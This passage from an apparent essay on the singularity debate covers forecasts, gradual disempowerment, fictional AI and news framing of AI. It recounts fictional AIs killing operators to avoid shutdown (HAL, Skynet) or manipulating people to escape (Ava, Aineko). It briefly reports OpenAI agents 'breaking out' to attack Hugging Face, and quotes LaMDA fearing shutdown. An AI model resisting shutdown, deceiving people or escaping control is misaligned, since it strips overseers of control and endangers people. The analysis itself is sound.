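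Kurzweil replied that he had not relied on his own list. He plotted fifteen lists, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and they showed the same trend. This answers the charge that he picked convenient events, but not the charge about memory, because all fifteen lists were compiled looking back from the present. Data that don't depend on memory would be better evidence. American income per person is one such measure, and its long-run growth rate has not risen. Kurzweil argues that such statistics leave out most improvements in quality, which is partly true, but they would have to leave out more every decade to hide the acceleration he describes.

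The second objection is that an exponential curve has no "knee", Kurzweil's term for the point where slow growth seems to turn into an explosion. If something doubles every decade, its graph for 2000 to 2100 has the same shape as its graph for 1900 to 2000, and only the numbers on the axes change. People at any date would therefore see past growth as slow compared with the growth ahead of them.

Kurzweil accepts that growth stays finite and uses "singularity" to mean change too fast for people without enhanced brains to follow. This is a reasonable reply, because people's reading speed stays the same while the pace of change increases, so they eventually fall behind. But when they fall behind depends as much on the people as on the pace of change, and it will happen sooner for mathematicians than for nurses.

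Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had compiled the lists of milestones, raised a third objection: natural growth follows an S-curve. It starts out almost exponential, slows as it approaches a limit and levels off. In the standard version,

growth rate = k × (1 − x/L)

where x is the present level, L is the limit and k is the initial growth rate. At 1 per cent of the limit, growth is still 99 per cent as fast as an exponential. Early data therefore reveal almost nothing about where the limit lies. Modis found that an S-curve also fitted the milestones, and concluded that they would soon start to come further apart.

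Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but says that a new one takes over when the old one levels off. In computing, vacuum tubes replaced relays, transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. So he was confident that computing would keep accelerating after the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. He has been largely right so far. When single processors stopped getting much faster, chips that do many calculations at once took over, and today's AI runs on them. But someone has to invent each new technology in time, and that has taken more and more researchers.

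The forecast for 2029 has held up better than the law. It once looked eccentric, but some well-informed people now expect roughly the same date. If it comes true, it will show that extrapolating the trend in the price of computing was a good way to forecast AI, but not that evolution has been accelerating towards 2045 for four billion years.

### The gentle singularity

Altman presented a milder version of the idea in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reports that people argued hotly about this on social media. The rest of the essay is much calmer, and Altman notes that robots do not yet walk the streets and that people still die of disease. He writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit". He also writes that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat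 behind, although it is one smooth curve, and so accepts that it has no turning point.

*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes the mechanism as several feedback loops running at once. AI speeds up research, the research produces better AI and robots, and the robots build the infrastructure for more AI. Altman expected systems that could produce novel insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027. The first forecast has come true in mathematics.

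A gradual singularity and ordinary fast progress can both follow a smooth curve, but one test for telling them apart is whether growth rates rise. If the feedback loops Altman describes are strong, each doubling should take less time than the last. The evidence for 2026 is mixed. AI's skill at choosing experiments has been improving faster than before, but growth in the wider economy has not sped up.

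Another test is whether experience still helps people plan. A hospital that orders equipment for the next ten years assumes that medicine will keep changing at a familiar pace. If sensible plans like this regularly became useless within a year in many fields, it would be fair to call the change a "singularity" even without a date for the turning point. Mathematicians may already be in that position, but most people are not.

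Altman's essay does not commit him to either test, which may be why he could place humanity past the event horizon in 2025, inside the singularity in July 2026 and on its eve in December. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi argues that Altman's essay tries to persuade readers that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be. The word "gentle" can suggest both that change will be slow and that it will end well, but slow change can still end badly, even though it is easier to adapt to.

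### Institutions that set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but they think the speed of the transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. Two of them had argued in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is a "normal" technology. They meant that people should stop treating AI as if it were a separate species, not that it is a minor technology, since they put electricity in the same class.

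The 2026 essay sorts opinions by whether a person takes AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a capable model and a changed society. Many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously but not the obstacles, and expect a century of progress within a few years. According to Kapoor and colleagues, some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake, because they see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. People who take only the obstacles seriously want technology to fit existing professions and rules, and may resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

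A common objection to the prediction that superintelligence will soon cure nearly everything is that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the objection is correct but that the discussion should start there. Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and seven to test. If AI cuts discovery to one year, the total falls from twelve years to eight. If regulators also find a safe way to halve the testing time, the total falls to four and a half years, so the reform saves almost as much time as the AI.

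The weak American growth figures support this account, as do scientists' growing backlogs of untested ideas. The account is less convincing for AI companies. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before it can use a new model, but an AI developer can use one for its own research the same day. The software loop could therefore speed up long before most hospitals had changed. New companies can also avoid some obstacles because they have no old way of working to give up.

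Kapoor and colleagues take the loop seriously but see a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical papers are consistent with this, because a computer can check a proof. The main open question is how much of AI research a computer can check in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models at a nonprofit they founded to study such bottlenecks.

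### Losing influence without a takeover

If institutions set the pace of change, it matters whom they serve. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its future through what they call gradual disempowerment. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI ability, conscious machines, or AI systems that seek power. It would still be a singularity in von Neumann's original sense.

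The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and artists.
2. AI comes to do this work better or more cheaply, so the need disappears.
3. Each handover makes sense to whoever decides on it, because a company or country that refuses will fall behind its rivals.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, people who earn nothing have less political influence, and then find it harder to protect their remaining income.
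5. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

The first step is plausible. Governments that rely on oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens than those that rely on taxes, although Norway shows that good institutions can last despite oil wealth.

The second step depends on how complete automation becomes. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models what happens to total wages as the tasks that need people run out. Wages collapse only if those tasks disappear fast enough to outweigh the gains from economic growth and from AI making the remaining workers more productive. Near-total automation could therefore leave people with good incomes, at least for a while.

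*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, disputes the fourth step on the grounds that people without wages can still own shares, land and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn something, governments can tax it. People with money also decide which films and books succeed, even if AI makes all of them. On this view, a few people would probably become enormously powerful and the rest would lose out. The notes include a guess that this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is ten times as likely as everyone losing power to well-behaved AI.

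This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it offers little reassurance to people who own no shares. Ownership also depends on courts and police. If a government no longer needs most citizens, they may find it difficult to keep their property, let alone obtain a share of someone else's. The small group at the top is harder to dislodge because its members could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a remedy. They would fail mainly if the advisers were subtly unreliable, which is again the problem of AI with the wrong goals.

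In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in all these scenarios, feedback only makes things worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people act on what they expect. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, workers who expect to become unnecessary might strike, vote for bans or start a larger conflict before machines could replace them. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity" because the approach of the technology causes it, whether or not the technology arrives.

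Resistance makes steady decline less likely but does not guarantee a better ending. A country that bans AI may lose ground to one that doesn't, and a conflict could lead a government to rely on automated police. Still, a slow process gives people time to notice it, which makes the fifth step the weakest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a suitably high standard, requiring that people lose their influence and also, permanently, every realistic means of restoring it. More automation does not prove either loss. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a believable account of how most people could lose power, but less so of how everyone could lose it for good.

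### What forecasters expect

None of these arguments provides a date, so researchers have asked people to estimate one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May, and the results were published in June. The panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that a certain kind of AI system existed, and when this would happen if it did. The system had to be available for anyone to buy, beat 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 per cent of their useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

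The median expert put the chance of it happening this century at 80 per cent. Assuming it does, the same expert gave a one in four chance of it happening by 2039, even odds by 2050 and a three in four chance by 2065. People often quote the 2050 date without that condition. Including the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the even-odds date to about 2057.

Those dates may be too late. The institute has found that experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on three earlier benchmarks. In this survey, the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

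*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic employees or research partners, compares what the American public and Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to do by 2030. According to the Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff responded in August. Among staff, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5 per cent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their present work by then.

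When the researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median result for American growth in 2030 was 5.4 per cent for the public and 17.1 per cent for the staff. Even the staff's figure falls short of explosive growth. The staff see new models early, but they also work for a company that profits from high expectations.

November brought two more sets of forecasts. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, then reported a conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster. An estimate from the forecasting group Sentinel, made earlier in 2026, completes the comparison:

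| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | AI beats most professionals at non-physical work, and most panellists agree | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Sentinel | AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | Median 2039, if there is no slowdown or catastrophe |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
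| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion makes AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Some of the gaps between forecasts arise because they answer different questions. Erdil gives a one in five chance of an explosion before 2029 and a median of 2040 for full automation, so he can sound alarmed or relaxed depending on which figure is quoted. Matching the best researchers is also a different achievement from doing every office job at a reasonable price. The panel's question adds a further delay because the system must be built and then recognised by the panel's members.

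Wording alone cannot explain the difference, because Sentinel's median is eleven years earlier than the panel's for an event that is harder to achieve. Sentinel assumed that nobody would slow AI down, and it asked different people. Timing also matters, because the panel answered months before the mathematical results of October, which did much to change Patel's mind.

Most of these forecasts cannot distinguish sudden change from gradual change. A forecaster would answer "2050" whether they expected AI to take over office work steadily between 2030 and 2050 or to change little until a leap in 2049. The long gap between the panel's 2039 and 2065 reflects its members' uncertainty about the date, not an expectation that the transition will be slow.

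A better question is how long it will take to get from one milestone to another, such as from AI that matches the best AI researchers to AI that matches the best experts in everything. Patel comes close to answering it, since he expects automated research to compress a great deal of progress into a single year. Erdil and Kokotajlo also gave odds on an explosion itself, but they are only two people. In the larger surveys about Good's argument, AI researchers were asked how fast progress would be once AI did nearly all the research, but not when that would happen.

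## What films and novels show

Films about AI seldom mention the dates and growth rates that forecasters argue about. Several researchers have counted what stories about AI contain and found that most fictional AI systems have minds, but far fewer stories show a machine suddenly acquiring one, and helpful machines are very common too. Fiction's reputation for telling one story, in which a machine becomes self-aware and turns on its makers, is therefore only partly fair.

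### Counting fictional machines

Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, come closest to counting conscious machines. With help from critics and a writer in a Japanese association of science-fiction authors, they chose 115 AI systems from works published between 1912 and 2019. Two experts scored each system from 0 to 1 on properties such as consciousness, language ability and human shape. A statistical method then sorted the systems into four groups:

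| Group | Example | Number | Average score for consciousness | Average score for human shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Astro Boy | 46 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Buddy (vehicles and equipment that work with people) | HAL 9000 in *2001* | 26 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Infrastructure | Skynet in *The Terminator* | 25 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Machine | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 18 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Of the 115 systems, 97 (84 per cent) belong to groups with an average consciousness score above 0.8. Most of the buddies look nothing like people, but they score almost as high as the humanlike robots. The infrastructure group is the newest, with no members from before 1970. When writers began to imagine AI as a network instead of a humanlike robot, they still portrayed it as conscious.

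The sample shows the range of fictional AI better than it shows what audiences usually see. The experts looked for variety, and when several systems were alike, they kept only the original. Nearly all the works come from Japan or the United States, and only seven of the systems first appeared in films. The consciousness scores may also partly measure autonomy, because Osawa and colleagues describe the buddies as having "consciousness (autonomy)". Stories make the two hard to separate. In *Star Trek: Voyager*, for example, a character says their world considers artificial lifeforms "sentient and responsible for their actions", a line that *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) quotes as typical of stories about AI.

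For films and television, Noessel (2018), in *Untold AI*, started with a list from a workshop and added shows from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. The result was 120 shows from 18 countries, with the United States far ahead. Noessel, a designer who writes about science fiction, asked what each show implied about real AI. He then ranked 35 such messages by the number of shows that contained them. Some of them correspond to routes to a singularity:

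| Rank | Message | Related scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI will be a useful servant | – |
| 2 | Evil people will use AI | – |
| 3 | AI will try to subjugate people | – |
| 9 | AI will evolve too quickly for people to manage | Intelligence explosion |
| 10 | AI will spontaneously develop sentience or emotions | Self-aware machine |
| 19 | AI will diminish the people who rely on it | Gradual loss of influence |
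| 32 | People will willingly copy themselves as AI | Whole brain emulation |
| 33 | People will pair with AI as hybrids | Enhanced humans |

By this ranking, runaway progress is slightly more common on screen than spontaneous awakening, and emulation and enhancement are near the bottom. Noessel found an awakening in only 12 of the shows, or one in ten. The 12 include *Short Circuit*, *Avengers: Age of Ultron* and *Electric Dreams*, in which a computer develops feelings after its owner spills champagne on it.

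The count of twelve awakenings is probably too low. The list omits *Terminator 2*, which is in the sample and has perhaps the best-known awakening in cinema. One person did the labelling, and he calls it more a craft than a science. A television series that ran for years counts the same as a single film, and the sample excludes novels, video games and most comedy. But even if the true number were twice as high, four-fifths of the films and series would have no awakening. Most screen robots, like C-3PO in *Star Wars*, have a personality from the start.

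Noessel also compared the shows with manifestos in which AI researchers and institutes set out what they thought mattered. Twelve of the shows' messages, including spontaneous sentience, matched nothing in the manifestos. The manifestos called for managing the effects of AI on jobs, which no show in the sample covered. The comparison reflects the priorities of 2018. For example, Noessel set aside stories about AI citizens because human-level AI still seemed a long way off, which is a much weaker reason now.

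Jobs feature more prominently in the work of Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, who surveyed 300 works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- People hope for much longer lives, and fear losing their identity ("inhumanity").
- They hope for a life free of work, and fear becoming redundant ("obsolescence").
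- They hope that AI will fulfil their desires, and fear that people will no longer need one another ("alienation").
- They hope for power over others, and fear that AI will turn against them ("uprising").

Of the fears on the survey's list, only an uprising requires a machine that acts against people. Obsolescence is the main worry about automating the economy, and the fear of losing one's identity applies to brain emulation and implants. The list doesn't show how common each fear is, because a fear would get one place whether it appeared in 20 works or 200. The survey also includes non-fiction, which may be the source of many of its warnings about jobs.

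In the newest count, *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) used software to sort the vocabulary in the plot synopses of 113 films into six classes. The largest, "antagonist", makes up 27 per cent of the text the software could classify. "Support", in which AI helps people fight their battles, makes up 22 per cent, and "institution", in which AI becomes part of governments and armies, makes up only 8 per cent. These are shares of text, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more. *Terminator* films dominate the antagonist class and *Star Wars* films the support class. The most typical words of the antagonist class include "door", "truck" and "pistol", so the class may partly reflect action scenes such as car chases. Peiro and colleagues did not record whether the machines were conscious.

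A more basic limitation is that the researchers built all these samples by looking for AI or robots, so a novel about a drug that raises intelligence, or about an economy that grows too fast for anyone to follow, would usually not qualify. The counts therefore can't show what share of all singularity stories involve a self-aware machine, only that when a story contains an AI system, that system usually has a mind.

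The machines people remember are even more uniform. In 2019 the German Informatics Society asked a representative sample of Germans about the best-known and most influential AI systems in science fiction. The top answers were all characters: the Terminator, R2-D2, the talking car KITT, Data from *Star Trek*, Agent Smith from *The Matrix* and Sonny from *I, Robot* (Hermann, 2021, *Artificial intelligence in fiction*).

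### The awakening plot

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", already has most of the awakening plot. Its robots are artificial workers made of living tissue, and a factory sells them so cheaply that people lose their jobs and eventually stop having children. A visitor who pities the robots persuades one of the factory's scientists to make some of them more like humans. They begin to resent their masters, organise a revolt and kill everyone except one builder. The play therefore contains both obsolescence and uprising. Humanity is already dying out when the robots rebel, but a revolt makes a more dramatic climax than a falling birth rate.

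HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), talks, plays chess and seems to have feelings from the beginning, rather than awakening during the story. One of the astronauts tells an interviewer that nobody can truthfully say whether the feelings are real. *Orga is not Mecha* notes that Kubrick consulted computer scientists, and I. J. Good, who had described the intelligence explosion three years earlier, also advised him. When HAL discovers that the astronauts intend to disconnect it, it kills all but one of the crew. HAL can't complete its mission while switched off, so it has the same reason to resist as Omohundro's chess robot. HAL says that it is afraid only when the survivor is shutting it down. The fear makes the audience pity HAL, but it isn't needed to explain the murders.

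In *Terminator 2* (1991), a cyborg from the future explains that Skynet, a computer system that controls American weapons, begins to learn "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, so it starts a nuclear war. The film spends only half a sentence on the accelerating learning, which is the part an economist would want to know about. The plot would work without the self-awareness, because Skynet, like HAL, would have a reason to resist being switched off anyway, but the film would lose the specific moment when a tool becomes an enemy.

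In *Ex Machina* (2014), the technology billionaire Nathan invites Caleb, a young programmer, to judge whether a robot named Ava is conscious. Nathan has built her mind from the data of his search company's users. Ava makes Caleb fall in love with her, escapes with his help and leaves him locked in the house. Nathan's real test was whether Ava could manipulate Caleb into freeing her. She would pass it whether or not she felt anything, and nothing else in the plot depends on whether she is conscious, so viewers can spend the rest of the evening arguing about it. Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics who advised the director, liked the film for that reason.

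### Why a plot needs a mind

Hermann argues that writers of AI stories mostly start with the drama they want and then imagine an AI that suits it, rather than starting with a technology and imagining what it might do to people. A plot needs a character who wants something, an event that changes things, and preferably an opponent who can speak, and a machine with a mind can provide all three.

A growth rate is hard to dramatize. As Noessel puts it, research and development are "just not cinegenic". In a faithful film about the software loop, r might rise from 0.9 to 1.1 without anyone noticing. Months later, a researcher would see that a line on a chart had begun to bend, and her colleagues would argue about whether it was a measurement error.

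A learning machine also makes a convenient hero. Hermann quotes the director Willi Kubica, who calls an AI that learns and adapts "the perfect thing to have for a story", because a character should learn something along the way. Noessel suggests more practical reasons, namely that it is cheaper to have an actor say he is a robot than to create one with special effects, and that a machine makes an easier villain than a person because the film doesn't have to portray any particular group of people as evil.

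Vinge pointed out that a writer can't work out what a mind far above her own would do, so she can't portray one convincingly. When the young Vinge proposed a story about a superhumanly intelligent person, the editor John W. Campbell told him that nobody could write it. Noessel similarly observes that films may never have shown a proper superintelligence, since the human characters keep outwitting the supposed one. A "superintelligence" on screen is usually a clever person with a computer's memory and familiar motives, such as fear, pride or revenge.

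Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids the problem of depicting the singularity by leaving it out. A few people who have skipped forward in time discover that everyone else vanished in the twenty-third century, and they can't agree on whether humanity became something greater or died out. The plot instead centres on a murder mystery among the survivors.

Hermann also argues that fictional AI is often a metaphor for human affairs. The robots of *I, Robot* stand for enslaved people, and critics have read Ava as a woman whose worth depends on how men respond to her. HAL, which insists that any mistake must be due to human error, resembles an organisation that can't admit its faults. All-powerful systems such as Skynet represent the helplessness people feel under a dictatorship. Osawa and colleagues similarly connect the robots of *R.U.R.* with slavery and racial discrimination. The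 metaphor of the oppressed machine requires the machine to be conscious, because an object that feels nothing can't be oppressed.

Hermann concludes that taking these stories literally distracts people from the real risks of AI, which she identifies as governments and companies using it to score, manipulate and watch people. She is right that a story about slavery is poor evidence about software. But the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is now a counterexample to her claim that the risks do not come from autonomous machines. The films were right to imagine machines acting on their own, though they wrongly suggested that a machine needs feelings to be dangerous.

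Stories can also help people examine a fear. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that fiction can explore worries that sound far-fetched, and that people can then dismiss those that prove unfounded. This works better when the story gets the mechanism right. Viewers of *Ex Machina* can see how Ava manipulates Caleb, but they learn nothing from the champagne in *Electric Dreams*.

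The dramatic explanation shows why a story needs a mind with motives, but not why that mind has to belong to the machine. A human villain with a powerful computer would do just as well, and "evil people will use AI" is the second most common message in Noessel's ranking. An awakening doesn't reliably make a good film either. Ten of the twelve shows with spontaneous sentience have a score on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and on average 43 per cent of critics liked them. Shows in which AI diminishes its users averaged 95 per cent, although there were even fewer of those. Awakening may be popular with screenwriters mainly because they don't have to explain where the machine's goals come from. Audiences also find it easy to believe in, because people readily see minds in things that behave as if they had one.

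### Stories that do without one

If the dramatic explanation is right, stories about the other routes to a singularity should have a different source of motives and opponents. In the best-known ones, that source is mostly people.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, talk to one another through screens and depend on a vast Machine for food, air and music. The Machine has no plans of its own. Over the generations people stop understanding how it works, and when it breaks down nobody can repair it, so they die. The story shows gradual disempowerment with no rival power taking over. Its conflict is between a mother who almost worships the Machine and her son, who wants to see the surface of the Earth.

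Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) is about the automation of the economy. Engineers have recorded the movements of the best machinists on tape, and the tapes now control the factory machines in the machinists' place. A giant computer decides how much of everything the country should produce. Hardly anyone goes hungry, but most people have nothing useful to do. The antagonists are managers, and the hero is an engineer who joins a revolt against them. The rebels smash the machines, and some of them soon start repairing the wreckage for fun.

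In Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), software directs the staff of a fast-food restaurant through headsets, one small step at a time. It needs to be no more intelligent than a good scheduling program. As such systems spread and robots take over the remaining work, unemployed Americans end up in bleak government housing, while a community in Australia that owns its robots in common lives in luxury. The technology is much the same in both places, so the story is about who owns it. Critics of the disempowerment argument also say ownership will matter most. *Manna* is more convincing as economics than as drama, with long passages in which one character explains the system to another.

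Even stories about lost jobs often feature a robot with a personality. *Work in the Future* (Graham, 2026) discusses several short films on the subject. In *TempBot* (2006), a robot office worker becomes infatuated with the human resources manager and works faster to impress her. In *The Chef* (2021), a restaurant owner brings in a humanoid robot called William to learn from an ageing Chinese cook, who grows fond of it because it is more attentive than his human assistant. Protesters who have lost their jobs to robots, including the assistant, then destroy William. Real kitchen automation looks more like the ramen machine that Graham describes in a South Korean restaurant, which an audience would not mourn as it might mourn William. A worker there said the machine had reduced the workload but also the pride of cooking.

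*Real Artists* (2017), which Graham also discusses, has no such character. A young film-maker goes to a job interview and learns that a system called Big Semi makes the studio's films. It measures a test audience's emotions and adjusts each film until the responses are right. The system never speaks. A proud executive explains it to her instead, and the drama lies in whether she will take the job.

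Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955) is a closer test because it was also made into a television episode. In the original, automated factories built during a war keep using up the Earth's resources to make goods that the survivors don't want, and the survivors try to stop them. The factories pursue their goal relentlessly but show no sign of an inner life. Their representative is a machine with a limited set of responses, and the survivors get its attention by complaining about the milk in a nonsense word. In the 2017 television version, made for the series *Electric Dreams*, the representative is an android who looks and talks like a woman, and the heroine discovers that she is an android herself. The adapters kept the runaway factory and added self-aware machines, as the dramatic explanation predicts. One adaptation is only an anecdote, but it is better evidence than a list of original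 stories because the runaway factory was already in the story and only the needs of the drama had changed.

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) covers nearly all the routes to a singularity. It follows three generations of a family through brain uploads, companies that run as software, and machines that take planets apart to build computers. The family gives readers someone to care about while the economy becomes incomprehensible. The novel also includes Aineko, a robot cat that starts as a pet, becomes superintelligent and turns out to have been manipulating the family for years. Although the book contains a lot of economics, the scheming cat is easier to remember.

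Peter Watts's *Blindsight* (2006) goes furthest in separating intelligence from consciousness. A spaceship crew meets an alien vessel that answers them in fluent English. The crew's linguist gradually concludes that the vessel understands none of what it says, like the man in Searle's Chinese room. The aliens on board are far more capable than the humans but have no consciousness. Watts's characters come to suspect that awareness uses up resources and slows a mind down, which reverses the first step of the awakening argument. The aliens are frightening partly because they have no motives that a person could appeal to, though the novel still relies on a human narrator to feel that fear.

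## What the news and the public say

Critics of the awakening story often blame journalists as well as film-makers. In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) cite scholars who accuse the mainstream press of spreading tales of "scary robots" and of describing software as if it were human. They also cite several studies that found coverage of AI mostly positive and dominated by business. Both could be true, because a positive article about a new product may still say it "thinks".

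### Counting minds in news text

In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, published in *AI & Society* in May, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) counted how often reporters write this way. They collected 18,032 English-language articles about AI that 15 news outlets published between 2022 and 2024. In the articles that centred on language models such as ChatGPT, they used software to find every sentence with a model as its grammatical subject. They checked the resulting 2,188 sentences for three kinds of wording. To take invented examples, "ChatGPT wrote the essay" presents the model as an agent, "ChatGPT thinks the essay is good" gives it a mental state, and "ChatGPT is proud of the essay" gives it a feeling.

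| Articles | Number | Share of all articles | Share of those centred on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| About AI | 18,032 | 100% | – |
| Centred on language models | 1,631 | 9% | 100% |
| Present a model as an agent | 742 | 4.1% | 45.5% |
| Give a model an explicit mental state | 144 | 0.8% | 8.8% |
| Give a model feelings | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The 45.5 per cent is less alarming than it looks, because a sentence can make something an agent without leading readers to think it has plans, as in "The storm destroyed the bridge".

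The 0.8 per cent is a minimum because Nguyen and Wischnewski looked for mental states only in the articles about language models. The other 16,401 may contain robots and driverless cars that "want" or "decide" things. The zero also looks too low, though articles that give a chatbot feelings are probably very rare. In February 2023 a columnist for *The New York Times*, one of the 15 outlets, described how Microsoft's Bing chatbot had told him it loved him. A search for sentences whose subject is a named model could easily miss those whose subject is "it".

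Not all 144 articles encourage readers to believe in a machine mind. Some repeat a company's claims uncritically, some use "knows" as convenient shorthand, and some are attacks, such as those that call chatbots "bullshitters". But only about 6 per cent of the 2,188 sentences explicitly denied that the model was an agent, so reporters seldom warned readers against taking the wording literally. *The New York Times*, Singapore's *Straits Times* and the news agency AFP used mental wording more than other outlets, but an outlet's region made no difference, so the wording seems to depend more on a newsroom's style than on its country's culture.

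Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, report figures that sound quite different. Their annotators read 49 articles published in May and June 2023 by BBC News, *The New York Times* and the technology site *The Register*. They found at least one sentence that described AI in human terms in 43 articles (88 per cent), and at least one that did so explicitly in 23 (47 per cent).

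Much of the contrast comes from counting articles instead of sentences. Of the 756 sentences that made a claim, only 7.3 per cent were explicit. Articles had about 15 such sentences on average, so if the explicit ones were spread randomly, about 69 per cent of articles would have contained at least one. Only 47 per cent did, so the explicit wording was concentrated in certain articles. Shardlow and colleagues also used looser criteria. They counted "writes" and "says" as explicit, and their milder category included "learnt", which is hard to avoid in an article about machine learning.

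Reporters who choose their verbs carefully could still be preoccupied with conscious machines, so the topics of their articles also matter. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* wrote most often about generative AI's effects on society and the economy. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), an analysis of three leading American dailies, describes coverage that was cautious in tone and focused more on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or sellers.

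The pattern extends beyond the United States. In Nguyen and Wischnewski's articles, technology as a business was the dominant theme everywhere, with more about risk and ethics in Europe and North America and more about education and industry in Asia. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) identifies six main narratives in English and Spanish news from 2019 to 2024, including business, surveillance, the politics of data and "AI versus human". Stories that use the "AI versus human" narrative may be about job losses, such as a translator losing her job, rather than a robot uprising.

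### What the counts leave out

Many people read only the headline of a news story, and headlines have to attract attention. Sanguinetti and Palomo examined 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in five countries, published in the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They built an index of "AI anxiety" from nine features, such as verbs normally used for people with AI as their subject, references to the future, and mentions of AI escaping control or replacing people.

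The number of headlines rose from 273 in the first six months to 1,409 in the next six. The anxiety index fell by 7 per cent in the five national papers and rose by 61 per cent in the five regional ones, mostly because regional headlines more often mentioned dangers or presented AI as an agent that behaves like a human. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newsrooms suddenly had to cover a subject they had little experience with. Even so, positive headlines outnumbered negative ones throughout the year. The index also includes ordinary clickbait features, such as questions and pronouns, so a headline can score highly without implying that a machine has a mind.

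Pictures are harder to count, and Sanguinetti and Palomo acknowledge that their study leaves them out. An article about mortgage software would be classed as sober in all these studies even if it appeared under a picture of a glowing humanoid robot. This is a serious gap because a reader who glances at the page may remember only the robot.

The studies also leave out television, radio, podcasts and social media. Altman made both of his 2026 declarations on podcasts, and people on social media may be more willing to treat machines as human because no editor checks their wording.

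The articles stop in 2024, before AI agents could work for hours without help. Reporters probably present AI as an agent more often now, and they have better reason to. For example, "the agents broke out" was the clearest way to describe what happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### The LaMDA affair

Self-aware AI becomes big news when someone inside an AI company says it may have arrived. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) recounts the best-known case, that of Google engineer Blake Lemoine. His job was to check whether LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, produced hateful or discriminatory text. After long exchanges with it, he became convinced that it was sentient. The transcript he published includes a statement by LaMDA that it had a deep fear of being switched off, which would be like death for it.

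*The Washington Post* published his story on 11 June 2022, and news organisations around the world covered it. Google replied that the evidence did not support his claim, put him on leave and dismissed him the following month. Most experts who commented agreed with Google. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing, including stories about frightened computers, could produce LaMDA's words whether or not it felt anything.

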